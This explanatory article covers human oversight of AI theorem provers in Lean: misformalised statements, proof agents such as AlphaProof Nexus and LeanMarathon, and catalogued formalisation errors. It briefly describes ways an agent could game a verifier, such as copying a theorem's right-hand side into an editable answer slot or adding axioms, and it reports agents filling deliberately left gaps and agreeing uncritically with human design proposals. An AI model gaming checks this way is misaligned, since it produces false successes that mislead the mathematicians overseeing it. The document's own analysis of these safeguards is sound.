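# Human oversight of AI theorem provers: when experts must correct how a statement is formalised

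## What a proof checker certifies and what it leaves to people

An AI theorem prover writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, so that an ordinary computer program can check every line. If the check succeeds, nobody needs to read the proof to know that it is valid. This matters because some of these proofs are too long for people to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a proof of 13 million lines of code that the company's AI model Claude wrote in 11 days.

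The check does not establish whether the theorem in the code is the one somebody wanted. Mathematicians mostly state their claims in prose, which a person or an AI system has to translate into code before a machine can check anything. A mistake in the translation can make the formal statement false, so that no proof exists, or trivial, so that its proof is worthless. Human oversight of AI provers consists largely of finding and correcting such mistakes.

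### Lean, its kernel and its library

A *proof assistant* is a program that mechanically checks definitions, statements and proofs that users write as code. Examples include Isabelle, Rocq and Lean. Lean, which dates from 2013, is the most popular among mathematicians, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

In *Introduction to Mathlib*, Rothgang describes how a user imports what she needs from a library, writes a statement, and then proves it using *tactics*, commands that simplify the goal, split it up or search for a way to finish it. Tactics are complicated programs and may have bugs, but these do little harm because every tactic has to produce a fully explicit proof, which a small separate part of Lean, the *kernel*, checks from scratch. *Type Checking in Lean 4* defines the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic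 and check them.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, has a toy example in his slides, *Lean*. Call a number n odd if there is a k with n = 2k + 1. To prove that 3 is odd, one supplies k = 1, and the kernel confirms that 2·1 + 1 is 3. Supply k = 2 instead and the kernel rejects the proof, however clever the program that suggested it. (The kernel is software too, and has had a bug of its own.)

People who formalise a statement in Lean can build on its main library, *Mathlib*, which holds about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions by Rothgang's count, the work of 770 contributors. Sixty people review contributions, and 28 of them can accept one. So when a statement uses Mathlib's definition of a prime number, for example, experts have already reviewed that definition.

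Every proof is relative to *axioms*, statements that Lean takes as given. Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three axioms. The first makes two statements equal when each implies the other. The second makes two objects equal when a user has chosen to treat them as equivalent, and the third picks an element out of any collection that has one. Users can add their own axioms, and Lean cannot check whether a new one is consistent with the rest. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's official manual gives an example in which a user declares a false axiom and then proves 2 = 5 in one line.

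The placeholder `sorry` relies on the same mechanism. A user who writes `sorry` in place of a proof gets a warning rather than an error, which is useful for sketching, but `sorry` invokes an axiom that can prove anything. A finished proof contains no `sorry`, though looking at the theorem alone isn't enough to confirm this. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean's editor shows the double blue tick for a proved theorem even if a lemma it depends on still ends in `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom the proof depends on, directly or indirectly, so it reveals any remaining use of `sorry`.

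### A statement can compile and still be wrong

In Lean, a statement and its proof are separate pieces of code. *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, illustrates this with the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2. The code starts with a name, the variables a and b, and two hypotheses stating that a and b are nonnegative. The conclusion follows a colon, and the proof follows the sign `:=`. At first, the example has `sorry` in place of the proof. Everything before `:=`, together with the definitions it uses, is the *formal statement*. The same claim in ordinary mathematical prose is the *informal statement*.

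A statement compiles only if its grammar is right and every expression has a type that fits its place. The checker does not test whether the statement is true until someone submits a proof.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who in 2024 started a community project to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, shows what can go wrong with that very theorem. Fermat's claim is that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard's deliberately flawed version appears in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog. With a gloss after each double dash, which Lean ignores, it looks like this:

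```
import Mathlib                     -- load the library
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=   -- give a statement a name
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ,                   -- for all natural numbers a, b, c, n:
    n ≥ 3 →                        -- if n is at least 3,
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n                -- then the two sides differ
```

The first line gives ℕ and the power sign their library meanings. The second line uses `Prop`, Lean's type of statements, and the keyword `def` instead of `theorem`, so the code defines a statement without claiming it is true and needs no proof yet. The third line specifies which numbers the statement covers. The last two lines form an implication that reads the same as Fermat's claim.

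The third line is wrong because Lean's ℕ contains 0, while Fermat's claim is about positive numbers. If a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, the condition 3 ≥ 3 holds, but 0³ + 0³ = 0³, which contradicts the statement. This one counterexample makes the statement false for natural numbers. The code still compiles, but no proof of the statement ever will, and its negation can be proved in one line.

Excluding the all-zero case would not repair it, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample as well. The repair is to require that none of the three numbers is zero:

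```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The condition on c is redundant but harmless, because if a and b are positive, so is the sum of their powers, and c cannot be 0. Mathlib's own statement has the same content, spread over three short definitions. One can also keep the same formula but restrict the variables to positive integers. Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, a file from Buzzard's project, states the theorem this way, over ℕ+. It derives that version from Mathlib's inside Lean, which shows that a checker can verify how one formal statement relates to another.

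Other statements compile although a mathematician would call them senseless. Lean's type rules do block some nonsense: nobody can write in Lean that the number 2 is a bijection. But *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* collects oddities that get through and even have proofs. According to one of them, a certain set is a continuous, non-monotone surjection, which is a description of a function. apriiori's *junk theorems* (2025) identifies the set as the non-zero real numbers and explains the trick. In Lean a set of reals *is* a function, one that takes each real z to the truth value of "z is in the set". Both truth values occur, hence a surjection; the value goes from true to false and back as z passes 0, hence non-monotone. (It is continuous only because Mathlib puts a lopsided topology on truth values. Under the discrete topology, which apriiori names, the value would jump at 0.)

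Lean also gives a value to every division by zero, so Mathlib contains a theorem about the Riemann zeta function at 1, where textbooks leave it undefined. A stricter system could have a third truth value for undefined expressions. *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* (2021) argues against this because it would mean giving up classical logic.

A third example is worse than Buzzard's, though it looks better. In June 2023 Jireh Loreaux posted a joke "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, complete with non-zero conditions, on the Lean community's Zulip chat (Zulip Chat Archive, 2023). A few lines above the theorem, an instruction redefines powers of natural numbers so that every power equals 1. The theorem then amounts to 1 + 1 ≠ 1. Loreaux's imaginary author has buried the instruction somewhere in 500 files, and a reader who looks only at the theorem sees what appears to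 be Fermat's Last Theorem.

### The certificate and the claim

An author writes a formal statement F to express an intended claim I. When the kernel accepts a proof of F that uses only the standard axioms and no `sorry`, it certifies that F follows from those axioms, where every symbol in F means what the code defines it to mean. To conclude I from this, one also needs the premise that F implies I.

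Buzzard's F claims more than Fermat did, because it also covers zero. It implies I, so a proof of it would settle Fermat's Last Theorem, but F is false and has no proof. An AI system that tries to prove it will either find a disproof or run out of budget. Loreaux's example has the opposite problem, because its F has a valid proof that gives no reason to believe I. This is a *false success*, a valid proof of a formal statement that is weaker than the intended one or otherwise different from it. *FaithSieve* (2026), which describes a method for grading proofs, adds swapped objects and reversed implications to the ways a successful Lean proof can prove the wrong statement.

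In the logician's sense of "implies", every statement implies every true statement, so 1 + 1 ≠ 1 implies Fermat's Last Theorem. The second premise is therefore useful only if somebody can see that it holds from what F means, without already knowing that I is true.

A formal statement F is *faithful* to an informal statement I if F expresses the intended meaning of I. A *misformalisation* is a formal statement or definition that is not faithful. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, many of them open research problems, uses the term in this sense for statements, and sorts misformalisations by whether the error was introduced in translation or was already in the source. Proving a statement stronger than I is enough to justify believing I, but a faithful F must not be stronger, because it could then be false when I is true.

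Making "says the same" exact is harder than it looks. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, propose a definition. Consider all the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as renderings of a piece of prose, with a probability attached to each, and draw one of them, J, at random. Then F is ε-faithful if

Pr[ F ↔ J is provable ] ≥ 1 − ε.

The definition rightly allows different but equivalent renderings, such as the two repairs of Buzzard's code. But any two theorems are provably equivalent once both have proofs, so now that a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem exists, Loreaux's joke would count as faithful. In practice, Mohammad and Sheikh give the prover at most 30 seconds for each comparison, which keeps deep theorems from counting as equivalent to trivial ones but makes "meaning" depend on how good the prover is. Perhaps no purely logical definition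 does better.

*Autoformalisation* is the use of AI to translate informal mathematics into formal language. *LeanSide* (2026) separates work on statements, which makes up most of the research, from a smaller body of work on whole proofs. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) examines faithfulness in proofs, meaning whether a formal proof reaches its conclusion by the same route as the prose. The route matters to a student or to a mathematician who wants to recognise her own argument, but any valid route is enough to show that the theorem is true. A formal statement, however, must keep the meaning of the informal one.

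### Why a program cannot supply the second premise

The distinction is older than Lean. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, imagines being handed computer files that supposedly prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and divides the problem of believing them into two questions. A machine can answer the formal question of whether the files contain a correct derivation, but not the informal question of whether the derived statement is Fermat's Last Theorem, because that requires comparing a formal statement with an informal one.

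A checker can only compare code with code, and I exists in a sentence and in the head of whoever wrote it, along with unwritten conventions such as where the natural numbers start or which trivial cases do not count. Writing I out in Lean would only produce a second formal statement, and someone would still have to judge whether that one matched what the author meant. Mohammad and Sheikh contrast this with ordinary programming, where one can run the program and look at the results; between a sentence and its formalisation there is "no executable bridge". Programs can still gather evidence about whether the two match, some of it good, but that evidence is not a proof and the kernel plays no part in it.

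Pollack suggested a possible way out in a footnote. If mathematicians come to do all their work formally, using definitions that everyone accepts, they will state new conjectures in formal terms and there will be no gap to bridge. Mathlib has gone some distance in that direction. Anthropic reports that the 13-million-line proof uses only the three standard axioms, and that a *comparator*, a tool that matches the proved statement against a trusted copy, found it identical to Mathlib's statement of the theorem. Because the theorem is so famous and experts have read Mathlib's three definitions, this almost settles whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

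A new claim can be formalised incorrectly even when every definition it uses is correct. Buzzard's false version uses only correct, accepted definitions from Mathlib but combines them incorrectly. Even the strictest procedure in the Lean Language Reference, which uses the comparator, must assume that the trusted copy of the statement contains no human error.

Pollack thought a reader could skip the proof and check only the assumptions, the formal statement, and every definition the statement depends on, directly or indirectly. He judged this manageable, and no harder than doing the same for an ordinary paper. That seems right for Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It is less obviously right when an AI system also writes the definitions, especially in a project as large as Claude's, which proved 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way to Fermat's Last Theorem. When does a person have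 to step in? An expert could read the statement before the search begins, only if the search stalls, or once the proof is finished, to find out what it proves.

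## How proof agents work and which tasks people keep

A *proof agent* is an AI system that writes a formal proof, runs the checker, revises the proof using the error messages, and repeats until the checker accepts it or the budget runs out. It can work for hours without human help. How much work is left for people depends mostly on who writes the formal statement, which varies between systems.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus is a good system to follow in detail because *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) gives its pseudocode and prompts and describes running it on hundreds of open problems.

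### Inside AlphaProof Nexus

A run starts from a Lean file that a mathematician supplies. The file contains the target theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, along with the definitions and library imports that the theorem needs. The mathematician can add background in prose or useful lemmas in Lean. Markers fence off the parts that the agent may edit. Shortened, the file for a question about a certain set A + B of whole numbers looks like this:

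```
-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
                              -- room for lemmas and definitions
-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END
theorem target : answer(
    -- EVOLVE-VALUE-START
    default                   -- to become True or False
    -- EVOLVE-VALUE-END
  ) ↔ 0 < lowerDensity (A + B) := by
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
  sorry                       -- to become the proof
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END
```

The question is whether A + B has positive *lower density*, meaning that once N is large enough, the set always contains at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N. Nobody knew the answer, so the agent has to fill in True or False as well as the proof. In a problem from optimisation theory, the team instead put an algorithm's learning schedule between the value markers, and the agent found a new schedule and proved that it gives faster convergence. The agent can't change anything outside the markers.

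Because the answer slot is editable, an agent could copy the right-hand side of the ↔ into it, which would turn the theorem into "P if and only if P". The logic allows this, so a person who reads the result has to check the slot as well as the frozen text.

The language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, works in *episodes*. During an episode it reasons in prose and edits the file, and after every edit it receives the compiler's response. If a `sorry` remains at the end, the model adds a comment on what it has learned, and only the file carries over to the next episode. The prompt includes a warning that some of the problems may be open, along with the story of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.

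The basic agent runs several independent copies of this loop in parallel. The full-featured agent can also call AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system that learned to prove olympiad-level theorems in Lean through reinforcement learning. The model sends it the gaps in a draft, and for each gap AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. Proofs go straight into the draft. A disproof shows that the gap as stated is false, so the plan has to change. A failure message is much less informative, because the goal may be false or merely too hard. In one run on the A + B question, AlphaProof closed three of four gaps. The model then split the fourth into smaller lemmas, which AlphaProof also proved. Each episode allows at most five calls to AlphaProof and 90 edits.

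The full-featured agent also keeps a shared collection of drafts and ranks them. Lean is little help with this, since it can confirm that a draft still has gaps but not that it is a promising one. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore compares seven drafts at a time, judging how clear the strategy is, how plausible the remaining gaps are and how new the idea is. The system converts these rankings into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. To pick the next draft to work on, it takes the 64 with the highest ratings and computes for each

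q + 0.2 · √V / (v + 1),

where q is the draft's rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, v is the number of times the system has already picked this draft, and V is the total number of picks among the 64. When V is 100, a draft that the system has never picked gets a bonus of 2, more than any rating can offset. After ten picks the bonus is down to about 0.18, and the rating matters more. A poor ranking wastes money but can't make an invalid proof pass.

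At the end of each episode, a validator checks that the target theorem is unchanged. Once no gaps remain, a program called SafeVerify compares the proof with the original specification and looks for tricks such as an added axiom. Comparing only the theorem's text wouldn't be enough, because one of the editable blocks is directly above it and could contain an instruction like Loreaux's. These checks don't catch mistakes that were already in the input file.

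### Nine Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom's online catalogue lists over 1,200 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Volunteers had translated some of them into Lean for the Formal Conjectures collection. DeepMind ran the full-featured agent on all 353 formal statements available in early February 2026, and stopped each search after 3,000 episodes if it had found no proof.

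The agent solved nine of the 353 problems, or about 2.5%. Two of the nine are parts of a single problem from 1970, which several mathematicians had worked on. Two others are variants of catalogued problems, and one of those variants was not posed by Erdős. Each solved problem cost a few hundred dollars in computing, excluding AlphaProof, which cost roughly $60 per problem, and everything DeepMind spent on the 344 problems the agent did not solve.

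Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried the basic agent on the same nine problems, and to their surprise it solved them all. The full-featured agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the problems but cost about twice as much on most of the others. AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine, and neither did the basic agent with smaller Gemini models. The basic agent's success seems to come mostly from combining a strong language model with constant feedback from a compiler. The comparison is biased, though, because it includes only problems that the full-featured agent had already solved, so it doesn't show how many of the 353 the basic agent would have solved on its own.

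After each solve, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement captured the original conjecture. (For problems 125 and 741, an earlier proof had already led to a change in the statement.) Checking only after a solve saves a lot of expert time, because the experts read nine statements instead of 353, and it can still stop a false success from reaching the public. But some of the 344 statements whose searches failed may also have been wrong, and this check would not detect those errors.

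### Who writes the statement

In the Erdős runs, people wrote the formal statements and the agent proved them. This makes errors easier to catch, because someone has thought about each statement before the agent starts looking for a proof, but it requires a person who knows both the problem and Lean. DeepMind instead had Gemini write the statements for 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences.

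AxiomProver, from the company Axiom Math, takes a theorem in ordinary language and produces a file called `problem.lean`, which contains the formal statement, and another called `solution.lean`, which contains the proof. Biswal, Ono and Zhang (2026) used it on the three main theorems of *Chebyshev Quotients, Demazure Multiplicities, and Dyck-Path Models*. One of these concerns the polynomials defined by p₀ = p₁ = 1 and pᵣ₊₁ = pᵣ − x·pᵣ₋₁. By this theorem, certain quotients of these polynomials, written as power series, either stop after finitely many terms or have only positive coefficients from some point on. For example, p₂ = 1 − x, and 1/p₂ = 1 + x + x² + … has only positive coefficients.

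The input for this theorem was the prose statement and a line naming the version of Lean. AxiomProver had to determine how to express the polynomials, the quotients and "from some point on" in Lean. A second task covered the other two theorems and included the finished Lean file for the first. Biswal and colleagues call the work autonomous in the sense that nobody intervened mathematically in the proof script once the input files were in place. They had chosen the theorems themselves.

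The workflow, as described, includes no step in which someone compares `problem.lean` with the theorem printed in the paper. The files are public, so a reader who knows Lean can make the comparison.

A person can also prevent errors by settling doubtful points in advance. An appendix by Ono and Zhang to Granville (2026), *A Sum Formula for Finite Subspaces in Function Fields*, describes three AxiomProver tasks. For one of them, formalising an existing proof, the input included a short file with the instruction to assume finite dimensionality throughout. An expert reader would probably make that assumption without noticing, but in Lean it has to appear in the statement, and omitting it would change the theorem.

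In the other two tasks the agent also came up with the theorem. It sharpened one of Granville's inequalities in a special case, and it proved a result about a configuration he had suggested for study. Granville now proves a more general inequality that includes the sharpened one. In these tasks there was no earlier human claim for the formal statement to match. The risk is instead that whoever turns the Lean statement into prose for the paper might make it sound stronger than it is.

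Long proofs need hundreds of intermediate statements that nobody has written in Lean. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves all of these to agents. People supply a research paper and a list of target theorems. One agent drafts a skeleton of the whole argument, in which each lemma has a Lean statement, a prose statement and a `sorry`. The same agent writes the Lean versions of the target theorems, and a reviewing agent that can't edit anything compares them with the list.

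Other agents, called workers, then take one lemma each. Before trying to prove it, they are told to check the statement for errors by comparing the Lean with the prose and looking for an easily found counterexample. Workers aren't allowed to change the statement. If a worker finds a fault, it files an issue, and a repair agent with access to the original paper rewrites the affected part.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two papers about Erdős problems. It proved all seven targets, and 258 lemmas and theorems in total, in three runs that cost $257, $189 and $624. The agents also caught some errors that people could easily have missed. One target bounds an infinite sum, which a human reader would assume converges. Lean gives a sum the value 0 if it doesn't converge, so the formal bound also held for divergent sums until the agents added a condition that the sum converges.

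It makes sense for people to concentrate on the targets, because if a target is faithful and the kernel accepts its proof, a badly stated lemma along the way can't make the result false. At worst the lemma is useless, as happened when LeanMarathon tried to formalise an AI-made disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The disproof relies on number theory that Mathlib mostly lacks. The agents invented a dummy object, called it a number field and filled in the key step with placeholder values. The code compiled and passed every automatic check, but later steps needed a real number field, and the run got stuck.

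Wrong lemmas can still waste a lot of time. An earlier version of LeanMarathon ran for about twelve days on one of the two papers, filed 137 issues and ended with 26 gaps and no target proved. People stepped in twice with the original proof in hand and correctly diagnosed that the agents had built machinery the paper never used, but by then too much depended on it. Starting over with two changes worked. The repair agent could now see the original proof, and workers could no longer refuse a lemma because its proof looked long. The new run took about three days and 16 issues. An expert's accurate correction may achieve little if it comes after the agents have built hundreds of lemmas on the mistake.

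### How often people step in

Projects rarely count human interventions, but Xu and Odersky (2026) did so in *Agentic Proof Automation*, while using AI agents to prove in Lean that System Capless is sound. System Capless is a small formal model of a programming language whose types record which resources a program may use. The project runs to over 14,000 lines. The agents were ordinary coding assistants with one extra tool for running Lean. They used 2025 models, so current ones would probably do better.

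The study divides the work into 189 tasks. Agents completed 164 of them (87%), some with a person's help. People intervened in 16% of all tasks.

| Task | Number | Completed | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a stated theorem | 51 | 41 | 20% |
| Repair proofs after a change | 48 | 43 | 8% |
| Rework definitions and proofs | 35 | 28 | 23% |
| State and prove a claim given in prose | 23 | 20 | 35% |
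| Answer a question | 21 | 21 | 0% |
| Routine chores | 11 | 11 | 9% |

The percentages work out to about 31 tasks with an intervention, which Xu and Odersky define as a hint in ordinary language, an edit to the code, or both. For the present question, it would be useful to distinguish a *statement hint*, which corrects a formal statement or definition, from a *proof hint*, which advises on how to prove a statement that stays as it is. The published figures don't separate the two, so they don't show how many of the 31 tasks involved corrections to statements.

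The intervention rate is highest, at 35%, where the agent had to write the statement as well as the proof. Xu and Odersky attribute this to the translation from prose, where a person may have to explain what she meant or correct a misreading. Proving was no harder in these tasks, which took 8.3 compiler runs on average, the same as for theorems that people had already stated. This is consistent with the extra help going into statements. But the difference could easily be chance, because it compares roughly 8 tasks out of 23 with roughly 10 out of 51.

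Many of the other interventions must have been proof hints. Agents sometimes failed to find a lemma that the project already contained, and naming it in the prompt solved the problem. They struggled when a proof needed new auxiliary lemmas, unless a person broke the work into stages. They also kept misusing a Lean command for naming variables, despite repeated corrections.

In one case, the agent itself found the faulty definition. The researchers had added operations for reading and writing memory cells, which broke existing proofs, and they asked an agent to repair one file. It fixed ten problems in 14 minutes, then reported that one theorem had become unprovable. Under the theorem, a program step still works when every resource it isn't entitled to use is hidden, but the new rules let a program read any cell, including the hidden ones. The agent left `sorry` in the unprovable cases and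 explained the conflict. A person confirmed the diagnosis and told it to change the rules.

The agent couldn't have settled this by proof alone, because the theorem and the rules contradicted each other and either could have been wrong. Someone had to know which expressed the intended design. When the researchers in the same study used agents to think through design ideas, the agents agreed with whatever the humans proposed, which is a reason not to leave that decision to the agent.

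### Gaps that people leave open on purpose

So far a person or a fixed procedure has decided what the agent should work on. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University looked at what agents do when they choose for themselves. They replayed the histories of nine Lean projects, including Buzzard's on Fermat's Last Theorem. At each recorded change, they gave an agent the project as it stood just before, asked it to take the next step, and compared its edits with what people had done. They used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2.

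On the whole, the agents filled gaps in existing code, while people kept revising it. Between 59% and 92% of the theorems, lemmas and definitions that the agents modified contained a `sorry`, depending on the model, compared with 19% for people. People also made smaller changes, with a median of 20 characters against 84 to 150 for the agents, and were at least eight times as likely to delete something.

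People often have a reason for leaving a gap in a proof, but Lean marks every gap with the same `sorry`. They may be waiting for a result from another part of the project, or they may not have settled the structure of the argument. They may even know that the statement is false as written and plan to change it.

An agent that fills such a gap can waste its effort. The real project later changed the statements of between 25% and 48% of the open items that agents chose to edit. Many proofs of the old statements would have needed repair or been discarded. Some of this may reflect how often unfinished statements change, and the agents had no instruction to leave anything alone. Gyevnár and DeDeo concede that, given such a short prompt, it is not unreasonable to read `sorry` as a request for help.

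A fairly easy remedy may be to note in a comment next to the `sorry` why the gap is there and whether its statement is final. AlphaProof Nexus avoids the problem because a person marks what the agent may edit, and LeanMarathon gives a worker a lemma only after other workers have proved everything it depends on. Neither safeguard helps if someone wrongly marks a statement as ready.

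## The kinds of error made when a statement is formalised

A statement can be wrong even after someone has reviewed it and marked it as ready. Who can see the mistake depends on where it came from. Sometimes the person or AI system writing the Lean made a slip, and sometimes the original prose was incomplete or wrong.

The most useful record of such errors is in *Formal Conjectures*. The repository it describes, which Google DeepMind released in May 2025, stores each problem as a Lean statement with the prose version in a comment above it. Of the 7,559 statements, 1,642 are open research problems and 2,923 are results that already have a proof on paper. The rest are supporting facts, many of them there to test definitions. Contributors have found and fixed 291 misformalisations, which fall into three levels and six types:

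| Level | Type | What went wrong | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean groups the symbols differently from what the writer expected | 9 | 3% |
| Translation | Semantic | A Lean type or operation differs from its textbook counterpart | 103 | 35% |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The Lean has a wrong quantifier, a wrong connective or a missing hypothesis | 140 | 48% |
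| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | The prose omits a condition that specialists take for granted | 23 | 8% |
| Source | Reporting | The problem changed as people copied it | 15 | 5% |
| Source | Mathematical | The original problem does not express what its author meant | 1 | 0.3% |

The level of an error matters for oversight because it affects who can find or resolve it. When the prose is accurate and explicit, a Lean expert can find the error by comparing the code with it. If the prose leaves out a condition, the code may match it perfectly, and only someone who knows the field will notice the omission. Resolving an error in the source may require the original paper or the person who posed the problem.

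### Errors in the translation

A misplaced bracket caused the syntactic error in Erdős Problem 1054. The problem concerns a function f(n), the smallest number m for which the few smallest divisors of m add up to n. For example, f(6) = 5, because the divisors of 5 are 1 and 5, and no smaller number works. One question is whether f(n)/n grows beyond every bound, which mathematicians write as lim sup f(n)/n = ∞. Shortened, the two versions are:

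```
limsup (fun n ↦ f n / n = ⊤)      -- wrong
limsup (fun n ↦ f n / n) = ⊤      -- right
```

Here ⊤ stands for infinity. In the wrong version the equation sits inside the function, so Lean takes the lim sup of a sequence of truth values. That is legal, and the result means that f(n)/n *equals* infinity for infinitely many n. It never does, because f(n) is an ordinary whole number. A prover could therefore answer "no" without learning anything about divisors. (Both versions also introduce a set of density 1, one containing almost all whole numbers, and then never use it. This is odd but harmless.)

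Semantic errors are more common, and often involve the edge of a range. One definition in the repository was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd:

```
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)               -- wrong
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)     -- right
```

In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every natural number. The polynomial 1 + x has coefficient 0 at x², x³ and all higher powers, and 0 is even. No polynomial satisfies the wrong definition, which requires every coefficient to be odd, so any theorem beginning "for every polynomial with odd coefficients" would hold trivially. An earlier version of *Formal Conjectures* gives a different repair, which checks only the non-zero coefficients. That repair was still wrong on the ordinary reading, because it accepts 1 + x², whose coefficient of x is 0.

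Another definition failed at a single number. The growth function of a group counts the elements one can reach in at most n steps, where each step multiplies by one of a fixed finite set of generators. The group has polynomial growth if this count stays below C·nᵈ for some constants C and d:

```
∀ n : ℕ, GrowthFunction S n ≤ C * n ^ d     -- wrong
∀ n > 0, GrowthFunction S n ≤ C * n ^ d     -- right
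```

Only one element, the starting point, can be reached in zero steps, but C·0ᵈ is 0 whenever d is at least 1. The bound can therefore hold only if d = 0, in which case the count never exceeds C and the group is finite. The integers under addition have the count 2n + 1 and should qualify with C = 3 and d = 1, but the wrong definition excluded them and every other infinite group.

The formalisation of Erdős Problem 274 needed at least two repairs. The problem is whether a group can be divided into more than one coset, all of different sizes. A coset is a subgroup shifted by a fixed element; the odd numbers, for example, are the even numbers shifted by 1. The original formalisation applied Mathlib's general notion of a partition to subgroups. For subgroups, its covering condition requires only that the parts together *generate* the group, not that every element lies in one of them. The multiples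 of 2 and the multiples of 3 generate all the whole numbers, since 3 − 2 = 1, but neither set contains 1.

The repair was a new definition, which requires that the cosets do not overlap and that their union is the whole group. The condition about different sizes still had a hole in it:

```
(Set.range P.parts).Pairwise fun A B ↦ #A ≠ #B     -- after the first repair
∀ i j, i ≠ j → #(P.parts i) ≠ #(P.parts j)         -- now
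```

`P.parts` lists the subgroup behind each coset. The older line turns this list into a set, which removes repeats. If the whole numbers are divided into evens and odds, both cosets come from the same subgroup, the even numbers, so the set has one member and there is no pair to compare. This ordinary division would therefore have counted as one with "different sizes". The current line compares the list entries directly, so it detects the repeat.

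Finding either fault takes close knowledge of Mathlib more than of group theory. Misrepresentation, the largest category, is less exotic. In Erdős Problem 944 the mistake was a quantifier:

```
∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ (G : SimpleGraph V), …                   -- wrong
∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ (V : Type u) (G : SimpleGraph V), …      -- right
```

V is the set of vertices of the graph G. In the wrong version, V was declared earlier in the file, and Lean treats such a variable as "for every V". The statement therefore required a suitable graph to exist on every possible set of vertices, including a set with only one. This is impossible because one condition is that the graph needs k colours, with k at least 4, and a single vertex needs only one colour. As in Loreaux's joke, the cause of the error is outside the theorem itself.

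A missing hypothesis usually makes a statement too strong, and an extra one makes it too weak. The formal statement of Erdős Problem 124 had an unintended extra hypothesis. Boris Alexeev gave the formal statement to Aristotle, Harmonic's AI prover, which found a proof that didn't use the extra hypothesis, so the proof also worked for the intended statement. If the proof had relied on that hypothesis, it would have seemed to prove the intended statement but proved only a weaker one.

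### Conditions that the prose leaves out

Problem 58 on the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems is about two sets A and B of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The question is whether some sum of a member of A and a member of B must be composite, that is, a product of two smaller numbers.

```
∀ᵉ (N ≥ 1) (A ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N) (B ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N), …          -- wrong
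∀ᶠ N in atTop, ∀ᵉ (A ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N) (B ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N), …   -- right
```

The wrong version is false because it covers every N from 1 upwards. When N = 1, both sets are {1} and their only sum is 2, which is prime. The symbols `∀ᶠ N in atTop` mean "for all sufficiently large N". Green does not state this condition because number theorists who work on such questions assume it.

The counterexample at N = 1 is not enough to determine the right repair. A Lean expert might reasonably exclude only that case, but the statement would still fail at N = 4, where the sets {1, 3} and {2, 4} are large enough and their sums, 3, 5 and 7, are all prime. Other small cases would have to be excluded too. Someone who knows the field would see at once that the statement was not meant to cover small N.

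Erdős Problem 978 shows how long it can take to find all the missing conditions. Let f be a polynomial of degree k with integer coefficients that doesn't factor. A number is *m-power-free* if no m-th power greater than 1 divides it, so 2-power-free means squarefree. In its original wording, the problem is whether f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n.

For k = 3 the answer is trivially no, because the only 1-power-free numbers are 1 and −1, and a cubic polynomial takes each of these values at most three times. But in March 2026 Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978*, a page of the repository's documentation, had a version that allowed every degree above 2, including 3.

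That version did include a condition against another obstacle, a prime power that divides every value of f. It ruled out primes p for which p^(k−1) always divides f(n). This was not enough, because a smaller power already does the damage. Consider

f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 4.

A product of four consecutive numbers is always divisible by 4, so f(n) is too. This means f(n) is never squarefree, and the question for k = 4 is about squarefree values. Yet f passes the test with p^(k−1), which is p^3 here, because f(0) = 4 and no prime cube divides 4.

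By May Google DeepMind had changed the question to require that k is greater than 3 and not a power of two. This excludes cubics and the quartic above, but not

f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8,

which has degree 5. Its values are all divisible by 8 = 2³, so none of them is 3-power-free. (Neither polynomial factors, as the problem requires.) The wording in *Formal Conjectures* deals with this case as well. It keeps the conditions on k and adds that for every prime p there must be some n for which p^(k−2) does *not* divide f(n).

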